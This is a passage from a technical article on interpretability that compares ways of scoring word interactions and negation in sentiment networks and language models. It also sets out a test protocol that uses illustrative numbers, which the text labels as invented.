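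Contextual decomposition was almost perfect on addition, with correlations above 0.999 for both numbers. On subtraction, its correlations averaged −0.26 and −0.50, so the sign for the first number was wrong. Gradient times input reached 0.98 and −0.99, and LRP did about as well. A bag-of-words model could solve the addition task, where order is irrelevant, but not the subtraction task, where the network has to remember which number came first.

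Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates in these networks were close to fully open or fully closed, where dividing up the curve is least accurate. A one-unit network doing arithmetic is very different from a sentiment classifier, and three of the four researchers had helped develop the LRP rule that did well. But subtraction involves no interaction, since each number always contributes the same amount per unit. If a method can't recover even those contributions, plausible histograms aren't enough evidence to support its negation scores.

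### How much the split depends on its rules

Contextual decomposition splits the hidden state into two parts that always add up to the true state, but many other splits would too. The result depends on how the method divides the activation functions and which part it assigns each cross term to.

Jin and colleagues point out that even after averaging over orderings, a phrase's supposedly separate contribution still varies with the words around it. In the tanh example, an input of 1 from the phrase got a share of 0.48 when the context supplied −2, but it would get 0.76 if the context supplied 0.

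Murdoch and colleagues always put a constant first in the orderings because this improved their results. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, argue that this gives the constants too large a share, since it makes their contribution independent of the size of the other inputs. They discovered the effect only after reviewers had seen their paper. Switching to all possible orderings changed their numbers but not their main conclusions, which concerned grammar and gender in a network that predicts text.

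A more basic choice is how to sort the cross terms. Jumelet and colleagues count 15 in the memory update, of which 5 count toward the phrase under the original rules. They also tried crediting the phrase with its own signal after the context had gated it. This was meant for verbs, because the subject determines whether a verb is singular or plural, while the words between them determine when the network must use that information.

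For sentiment, the same change would partly defeat the method's purpose. In the memory example, the product of the context's share of the gate and the phrase's share of the new material is −0.3 × 0.9 = −0.27. Assigning this term to the phrase lowers the phrase's contribution from 0.63 to 0.36. If "not" acts on "good" through such a term, the revised rule counts part of the negation in the score for "good". The network is the same under both rules, and its behaviour does not determine which word the product should be assigned to.

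Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended contextual decomposition to other architectures. They found that the original rules worked poorly on deep image networks, so they changed how the method divides bias terms and activation functions. When Jin and colleagues applied the revised rules to their treebank LSTM, the correlation with bag-of-words weights fell from 0.62 to 0.25, and the correlation with human ratings of phrases fell from 0.47 to 0.19. Both measures are imperfect, but such large drops show that the two sets of rules give very different scores for the same network.

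An interaction calculated from four readouts doesn't have this problem, since anyone who feeds the network the same four texts will get the same number. But some of those texts have missing words and may be unlike anything in the training data. Contextual decomposition avoids unnatural texts but relies on more arbitrary rules.

### Interaction scores since 2018

Recent methods mostly calculate interactions from the network's outputs instead of splitting its hidden state. A Shapley interaction averages the interaction between two words over versions of the sentence with different subsets of the other words removed. A Banzhaf interaction does the same but gives every subset equal weight. Either can assign a separate score to the pair "not" and "good", wherever the two words appear in the sentence.

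The obstacle is the number of versions, since a 20-word sentence has about a million and every extra word doubles the total. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) run the model on a sample of versions, fit decision trees to the outputs, and calculate the interactions in the trees exactly. They can then correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, including some text datasets, their estimates were closer to the true values than those of the previous best methods.

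The correction becomes less reliable as the input gets longer, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. This covers most treebank sentences but not a 175-word Yelp review. Their tests measure how well the method approximates the interaction index. Even an exact calculation is affected by how the network behaves on texts full of gaps, which the tests don't cover.

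*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interactions on a few sentences. Attention weights control how much information passes between words in a transformer, but this result suggests that they can't simply be read as interaction scores.

Information about a negator can also move to the positions of other words. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traced it by swapping parts of the model's internal activity between paired prompts with and without a negation. Most of the negator's effect reached the end of the prompt through words that described the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and little of it went there directly. A score for the model's activity at the position of "capital" would therefore partly measure the negation.

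Studies of GPT-2 disagree about where the model handles negation. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that the negation signal peaked around layers four and five, in a handful of components. Hatua, who studied sentiment, had found that the last four layers did most of the handling. The findings may differ because of the tasks or measurements used, since one layer could first detect "not" and another correct the sentiment.

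Another approach is to score groups of words. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups, so "not very good" can get a single score. Participants in the study rated these explanations as more useful than those of two automatic methods, but their ratings measure preference rather than faithfulness. A single score for the group also doesn't show how "not" affects "very good".

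Singh and colleagues score words and phrases in a hierarchy. Their method starts with single words and repeatedly adds a neighbouring word where this changes the score most. In their illustration, "very" and "good" first form a very positive phrase, which "not" then makes negative. They also used the method to diagnose an error. Their LSTM correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. It went wrong only when the two phrases were joined, where it predicted positive.

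The scores in this hierarchy come from the revised rules that did badly in Jin and colleagues' comparison. Jin and colleagues score a phrase by replacing the words around it with samples from a language model, removing the phrase from each version, and averaging the changes in the output. On BERT, this method's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of treebank phrases, compared with 0.31 for contextual decomposition. On the LSTM, the correlation was 0.56, the same as when the network was given the phrase alone. For a small recurrent network, scoring the phrase alone therefore seems to work about as well as sampling the words around it.

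Janizek and colleagues extended integrated gradients to pairs of words by applying the method twice, and called the technique integrated Hessians. They used it to compare two classifiers on "this movie was not bad". A transformer predicted positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network predicted negative and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions help explain why the models disagreed, which would be hard to see from a single score for "bad".

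Even this method doesn't fully separate a word's effect from its context. For the function $s = g - 2ng$, integrated Hessians gives "good" an effect of +0.5 of its own, although "good" alone scores +1. It gives "not" −0.5, although "not" has no effect alone. The pair gets the remaining −1, which is half of the true interaction of −2, and the other half is included in the scores for the separate words.

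## How to test a word valence map for context effects

According to a word valence map, the network's readout for any text should equal the sum of its word scores plus a constant. Researchers can check this on short texts in which modifiers should matter. If the sums match the readouts, the map is faithful to the network for those texts. Comparing the same readouts with human ratings tests whether the network scores the phrases as English speakers do. A complete test includes both comparisons and reports their results separately.

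### Building the phrases

The simplest test sentences share a fixed frame, such as "The food was ___ ___," with a modifier in the first gap and an adjective in the second. Every modifier should appear with every adjective, and half of the adjectives should be positive and half negative. If the mix is unequal, the average effect of a negator depends on the mix as well as on the network.

The list of modifiers should draw on both grammar and the network itself. Grammar is needed because the network might wrongly ignore some modifiers. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* prints the negators used by VADER, a rule-based sentiment program, including "seldom", "without" and "despite" as well as the many forms of "not". Other modifiers can be found by searching for words that change the network's response to later words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this and found "zero", which is not on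 VADER's list.

A word's contribution depends on its position, so the comparison text needs a neutral word where the modifier would be. In their test reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added empty steps to the version without modifiers so that its words lined up with those in the other versions. For their barcodes, they used "the" as a neutral word to compare with "not" and "extremely".

"The food was also good" is a better control for "not" than "The food was the good", which is ungrammatical and may make the network respond oddly. Using several control words is safer than using one, because a quirk of "also" could be mistaken for an effect of "not". Each text should also have neutral words before it and empty steps after it, to limit other effects of position.

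Combining ten negators, ten intensifiers, ten downtoners and ten control words with 100 adjectives in five frames makes 20,000 short texts. A small network can process them quickly, but collecting human ratings for all of them would be expensive, so people might rate only a sample. Running the network twice on the same text adds no information because the readout will be identical. The uncertainty comes from the choice of words and frames, and from the training run. A claim about GRUs in general, rather than one GRU, requires testing several trained networks.

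### From readouts to interactions

The logits in this table are invented. They are a network's readouts for "The food was also good" and the three matching sentences.

| | "good" | "bad" | Gap between "good" and "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "also" | +1.3 | −1.1 | 2.4 |
| After "not" | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Change due to "not" | −1.9 | +1.3 | −3.2 |

Replacing "also" with "not" lowers the readout by 1.9 before "good" and raises it by 1.3 before "bad". An additive map must predict the same change in both columns, so it cannot reproduce the −3.2 change in the gap between them, shown in the corner.

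To divide the −3.2 between the two adjectives, the researcher needs a neutral one. Suppose the readout is +0.1 for "also Italian" and −0.4 for "not Italian". The change of −0.5 is what "not" does when there is no sentiment for it to modify. Subtracting it from the other two changes gives the interactions:

$$I(\text{not}, \text{good}) = -1.9 - (-0.5) = -1.4$$

$$I(\text{not}, \text{bad}) = 1.3 - (-0.5) = +1.8$$

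Suppose a map has a constant of +0.1 and scores of +1.2 for "good", −1.2 for "bad", −0.5 for "not" and zero for the other words. It predicts the two "also" sentences perfectly. Its sum is +0.8 for "not good", which is 1.4 too high, and −1.6 for "not bad", which is 1.8 too low. These errors equal the interactions, because the map's scores are right wherever words don't interact.

Any test of a published map should include the best possible additive fit, to separate errors due to the map's particular scores from errors due to adding scores at all. A computer can find this fit by choosing the additive scores that best match all four sentences. Even these scores miss every sentence by 0.8, a quarter of the 3.2, so badly chosen scores can't explain all of the error.

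The tester should repeat the calculation for each pair of adjectives and each modifier, and plot the results individually, because an average could hide an exception like "never better".

### Comparing the readouts with human ratings

Readouts and ratings use different scales, so a researcher has to use unmodified words to convert one into the other. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, "good" scores 0.556, and in the invented example it adds 1.2 to the readout, so one point on the human scale would correspond to about 2.16 on the network's. A real conversion would fit a curve to many unmodified words, and it should exclude the modified phrases that the researcher will later test.

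The average effect of "not" puts "not good" at about −0.40 on the human scale, which converts to −0.87 on the network's scale, or −0.77 after adding the constant of +0.1. The network's score of −0.6 is milder than −0.77 by 0.17. This is slightly more than the smallest difference that people reliably notice, which is 0.069 on the human scale, or 0.15 on the network's.

This calculation doesn't use the map's sum. If the network had scored "not good" at +0.8, the map would have been perfectly faithful to the network for that phrase, even though the network's score would have been wrong.

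### Why "not bad" is the decisive phrase

Three kinds of network can give the same readouts for unmodified words. The numbers are again invented.

| Network | "also good" | "also bad" | "not good" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | +1.3 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| Treats "not" as a negative word | +1.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Responds differently to words after "not" | +1.3 | −1.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

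Testing "not good" can identify a network that ignores negation, but it can't distinguish a network with a mechanism for negation from one that gives "not" a fixed score of −1.9, because both get the phrase right. The fixed score makes "not bad" more negative than "bad", whereas people read it as less negative. The decisive test is therefore whether the readout for "not bad" is higher than the readout for "bad" with a control word in front.

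People place negated negative words near neutral, so the readout for these words doesn't have to be above zero. A test that required a positive prediction would fail some networks that agree with people. Socher and colleagues also analysed negated positive and negated negative sentences separately. Pooling them would let good results on the easier kind hide failures on the other.

A network can pass this check and still handle negation badly. A network that only weakened every word after "not" might score "not good" at +0.3 and "not bad" at −0.1. Both scores would shift in the right direction, and the map would fail to predict either shift, but "not good" would still count as mild praise, an error that only the comparison with human ratings would reveal.

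A plot of many phrases can show how negation changes their scores. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) plotted each phrase's score without a negator on the horizontal axis and its score with one on the vertical axis. The points fell from left to right because strongly positive phrases became negative and strongly negative ones became positive. They would have risen if the network had treated "not" as a negative word, since better words would still have made better phrases. "Not so good" and "not too bad" moved to neutral, and neutral phrases stayed neutral. However, training included an extra term for negation, with a separate learned transformation for each negator, so the plot doesn't show what an LSTM learns from review labels alone.

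Another test, which doesn't require word scores, compares "The food was good, not bad" with "The food was bad, not good." The two sentences contain the same words, so every additive map gives them the same sum. A network can still score them differently without capturing negation, for example by giving more weight to the last word. Replacing "not" with "also" in both sentences shows how much of the difference comes from word order alone.

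### Scope and distance

A network can pass the "not bad" check and still apply negation to the wrong words. Plisiecki (2024), in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*, gives a clear example of a scope failure. The model in that study is a graph network, which passes information between words along the grammatical links of a sentence. It never receives the words themselves, only their parts of speech, their grammatical relations and an emotion score for each one. Its valence predictions run from 0 to 1:

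| Sentence | Predicted valence |
|---|---|
| "I am happy" | 0.68 |
| "I am not happy" | 0.43 |
| "I am happy, and tall" | 0.69 |
| "I am happy, and not tall" | 0.431 |

The valence falls by 0.25 in the first pair, which looks like successful negation, but it also falls by 0.259 in the last sentence, where "not" applies to "tall" and should not affect "happy". Plisiecki also found that the network gave "not" a lot of weight when it combined the words, but that the emotional information from "happy" did not pass through "not". Plisiecki concludes that the network relies partly on heuristics. On a standard collection of rated sentences, the same network's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human valence ratings, compared with 0.45 for averaging word scores, so its better overall performance did not ensure that it applied negation to the right word.

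An additive rule with a score of −0.25 for "not" reproduces all four predictions to within 0.01. The sentences are therefore no evidence that the network does more than treat "not" as a negative word. Comparing "I am sad" with "I am not sad" would have tested that, but the paper doesn't report those sentences. People might also hear a little regret in "not tall", but hardly enough to cancel "happy".

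Scope and distance usually go together, since a negator tends to be close to the words it affects. A test has to separate them:

| | Close to "not" | Far from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Inside its scope | "The food was not good." | "I did not find the food at this place good." |
| Outside its scope | "It was not cheap. Good food." | "It was not cheap. The food at this place was good." |

For each cell, the researcher measures the gap between the sentence with "good" and the same sentence with "bad", first with "not" and then with a control word. The gap excludes the sentiment of "not cheap" itself, which is the same in both sentences. A network that follows grammar should shrink or reverse the gap in the top row only. If the effect of "not" fades with distance, the gap should change in the left column only. The decay rates measured with empty steps in the Yelp GRU suggest that little of the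 negation would survive the six words between "not" and "good" in the top right sentence.

Varying the distance from the negator one word at a time shows more than testing a single long sentence. In the toy language, repeating "the" could add the extra words, but English needs neutral phrases of different lengths after the negator, such as "as far as I could tell". These phrases need checking too, because some, such as "at all", strengthen the negation.

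Barnes and colleagues found that "not" negated a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", in 8% of the negated sentences that classifiers got wrong and 3% of those they got right. With samples of about a hundred sentences, this difference could be chance. But such sentences are easy to add to a test, and each can be compared with a simpler sentence that has the same distance between the negation and the adjective.

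### Double negation, downtoners and rare pairs

"The food was never not good" is praise, but a map adds a negative score for each negator, so it predicts a lower readout than for "not good". The simplest version of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's formula would make a similar mistake if two modifiers' effects on the hidden state added up. With the earlier invented numbers, the first negator's effect has faded to about −1.4 when the second adds −2, so "good" contributes 1 − 3.4 = −2.4, compared with −1 after a single "not". We can't tell from the toy language whether a GRU avoids this mistake, because the toy reviews excluded such phrases.

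Downtoners such as "slightly" help test whether a network gets the size of a change right. Like "not", "slightly" should lower the scores of positive words and raise those of negative ones, but without crossing neutral. A network that scores "not good" at +0.4 may be treating "not" as a downtoner, and comparing that score with the one for "slightly good" would show whether it is.

The expected effect of a word like "less" should come from human ratings, because it can make a phrase positive. Barnes and colleagues give the example "It was a lot less hassle". They also describe verbs that shift sentiment, such as "lessen", "reject" and "miss". The test should put these verbs in their own group, because a list of adverbs and negators leaves them out.

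A network can also learn a common phrase such as "not bad" as a unit, because reviewers write it so often. A network that had memorised a few dozen such phrases would do well on an ordinary test without any general way of handling "not". The test therefore needs pairs of words that are each common in the training reviews but never occur together there.

Searching for missing pairs may turn up combinations that people avoid because they sound odd. A cleaner method is to choose 20 ordinary adjectives, remove every training review in which a negator comes shortly before one of them, and train a new network on the rest. If the new network handles "not" before these adjectives as well as before others, it can't be relying on memorised phrases. This result would be evidence about the type of network and its training data, and only indirectly about the original network.

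### Words that give the answer away

Words with negative prefixes, such as "unhappy", are a useful control for negation. If a network assigns each vocabulary word its own input slot, its input doesn't show that "unhappy" is "happy" with a negative prefix, so it has to learn the two words separately. A word valence map can therefore score "unhappy" correctly without representing negation. If the network gives "unhappy" a negative readout but "not happy" a positive one, it has learned the valence of "unhappy" but failed to combine "not" with "happy".

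Most language models split rare words into pieces, so they may process "un-" and "happy" separately. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 on 2,089 words with negative prefixes or suffixes and 2,055 counterparts without them. After seeing two examples, the models classified between 77% and 89% of the negated words as containing a negation, and at least 94% of the others as not containing one.

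A test can easily confuse negation with negative sentiment. "Fearless" and "incredible" contain negative affixes but usually express praise, and GPT-4 missed the negation in some such words. When judging the sentiment of single words, Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 often labeled neutral words with negative affixes as negative. A balanced test therefore needs both positive words with negative affixes, such as "fearless", and negative ones, such as "careless".

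Truong and colleagues also replaced the affix with a separate "not" in film-review sentences, turning "uninteresting" into "not interesting". Average accuracy fell slightly, so the single word seems to be the stronger cue, although some of the edits may have sounded awkward. The comparison is useful because it keeps the intended meaning while changing how much the model has to combine.

To prevent the models from relying on familiar words, the researchers attached affixes to invented ones, as in "dis-roagly". The models now recognised only 43% to 63% of the negations. Most mistakes involved affixes such as "re-" and "para-", which are negative in some words and not in others. This suggests that the whole word must be familiar for the models to interpret its affix. The method is limited as a test of sentiment because "roagly" has no valence to reverse.

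Another approach is to remove the sentiment words but keep the situation. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories that evoke eight emotions without naming them, each with a matched control. In one story, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. The control has the same characters, papers and phone, but the fund has grown by 4%. A model can't tell the two versions apart by spotting words like "furious".

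An existing emotion classifier gave the emotional stories a higher average probability of being emotional than the controls (0.44 against 0.24). But it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. Those texts came from a different collection, so the lack of emotion words may not explain the whole difference. The classifier also had only seven classes for eight emotions, and it assigned most of the stories to disgust.

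Single words can still provide evidence of emotion after emotion words are removed. VADER still scored the emotional stories differently from their controls, because of words like "death" and "wrong". Keeman notes that these scores often had the wrong sign, with a slightly positive median for rage and a negative one for amazement. A stricter test of a word valence map uses pairs of texts with equal sums of word scores. The map then predicts no difference, so any consistent difference in the network's readouts must come from something the map omits.

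A small network trained on Yelp reviews might respond the same way to both stories about the college fund. This would be a failure of understanding, but not evidence against the map, which also predicts no difference.

### Responding to negation and getting it right

A shift in the right direction can leave the answer wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* measures the two separately. For this 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 pairs of questions in four formats each, 648 pairs in all. One prompt reads "An animal that is not an amphibian is", and its partner has "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair comes with two candidate answers, here "dog" and "frog". ("Indeed" keeps the words aligned, but it would be a doubtful control for sentiment because it can add emphasis.)

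A model answers the negated prompt correctly if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog". It is sensitive to the negation if replacing "indeed" with "not" raises the logit for "dog" relative to "frog" by any amount. If the logit for "dog" is 4 lower than the logit for "frog" after "indeed" and 1 lower after "not", the model has responded strongly to the negation but still answers "frog".

This happened often. Across six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3:

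| Measure | Range across the models |
|---|---|
| Correct on prompts without negation | 92–97% |
| Correct on negated prompts | 45–58% |
| Sensitive to the negation | 95–98% |

To check that the high sensitivity was not due to chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the candidate answers with random words 500 times for each model. The average shift for the random words almost never exceeded the shift for the real answers. They also repeated the test with several acceptable answers per prompt, which raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%. Allowing only one answer therefore explains some of the errors, but a large gap remains.

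The researchers argue that an accuracy near 50% comes from a bias towards the answer that would fit without the negation, rather than from guessing. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, which guessing would not cause, and then recovered.

If "not" lowers the readout for "awesome" from +3 to +1, the network is sensitive to negation, and an additive map may even predict the change correctly, but the network still scores "not awesome" as praise. Similarly, a modifier barcode with the right sign shows only that the modifier shifts the readout in the right direction, which may not be far enough to give the phrase the right valence.

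Zhou and colleagues also examined how two of the models process a phrase like "not Y". One possibility is suppression, in which the model first makes every answer that fits the question more likely and then makes those related to Y less likely. The other is construction, in which the model builds a representation of "not Y" that itself favours suitable answers. For "not gas", construction would make "solid" more likely, while suppression would only make "gas" less likely.

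A study of Llama 3.1 found that early layers moved information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Middle layers then carried information about the combined phrase to the end of the prompt. Disabling the attention modules around layer 14, which pass information between positions, sharply reduced accuracy, so the model depends on them for negation. For "not in Asia", the output of these modules made "America" more likely, and for a prompt that excluded Europe, it made "Europeans" less likely.

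A second language model judged whether such words were related to the phrase. It found evidence of construction in more than 80% of the examples and of suppression in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both and that construction matters more. It's plausible that construction matters more, but the percentages aren't a fair measure of relative strength, because one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers counted as evidence, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia".

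The study tested factual completion, not sentiment, and its prompts used explicit negators, not words like "unhappy" or "seldom". A sentiment network has no list of answers to promote or suppress, so the closest equivalent test would be whether the hidden state after "not bad" resembles the state after "decent" or is only a weaker version of the state after "bad". The study doesn't show which would happen in a recurrent network.

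### Four possible outcomes

Combining the two comparisons gives four results for each type of phrase:

| | Readouts match human ratings | Readouts don't match human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Map's sums match the readouts | The map describes the network, and adding word scores is good enough for these phrases. | The map describes the network, including its mistakes. |
| Map's sums don't match the readouts | The network uses context correctly, and the map leaves this out. | The network does something other than add these scores, and gets the phrases wrong. |

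Before the test, the researcher has to define what counts as a match. For human ratings, the smallest noticeable difference is a reasonable starting point. For the map, the researcher could compare its average error with the average change that modifiers cause. An error of 0.1 is small if "not" typically moves the readout by 1.5, but large if "extremely" moves it by only 0.2.

With the top left result, someone can use the map both to explain the network and to predict reasonable answers, but only for the kind of phrase tested. No additive map can achieve this result for a balanced set of negated phrases. If a study reports it for negation, the most likely explanation is that the set contained few negated negative words or that the study defined a match too loosely.

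The top right result means that the map describes the network accurately, but the network does not handle negation. The vanilla network that scored "awesome" and "not awesome" almost alike should produce this result, provided that its map gave "not" a score near zero. An auditor could use such a map to find phrases that the network will score incorrectly. However, the map does not capture negation, because the network does not represent it.

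The gated networks probably belong in the bottom left for simple phrases like "not awesome". The word scores may still be accurate there for unmodified text, but they need a correction for modifiers. For negators far from the words they affect, the same networks could fall in the bottom right. That result supports the fewest claims, because the map's failure doesn't show what the network does instead, and the fault may lie in the particular scores. The best additive fit would show whether it does.

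One network can get different results for different modifiers, so a single overall figure would be misleading. The results table should have separate rows for negated positive words, negated negative words, intensifiers, downtoners and scope.

### Adding a causal test with a random control

Readouts alone can't establish the mechanism. A network might get "not bad" right because "not" changes its response to "bad", or because it has memorised the phrase. A map can also agree with the readouts only because two context effects cancel in the frames tested. Intervening on the hidden state can separate these possibilities, because each would produce a different result.

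Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the directions used by modifiers and found that "not awesome" then behaved much like "awesome". The map makes this kind of experiment more exact by giving a target score for each phrase. In the invented example, the network scores "not good" at −0.6 and "not bad" at +0.2. If the removed directions carry the whole context effect and nothing else, the readouts should move to the map's sums, +0.8 for "not good" and −1.6 for "not bad", while those for "also good" and "also bad" should not change. If "also good" changes as well, the intervention has damaged more than the handling of modifiers.

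The same experiment needs random directions for comparison, because any sufficiently large disturbance could make a network worse at difficult phrases. These directions should be as active as the modifier directions during ordinary reading. Repeating the removal with several hundred random choices, as Zhou and colleagues did with random answers, shows how often chance alone would produce an equally large and selective change.

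The reverse experiment tests whether the modifier directions are sufficient to produce the effect of "not". The researcher lets the network read "The food was also", shifts the hidden state along those directions as far as "not" would have, and then supplies "good" or "bad". If the gap between the two words reverses with no negator in the text, the shift changes what the words contribute. Random shifts of the same length should leave the gap close to its usual 2.4.
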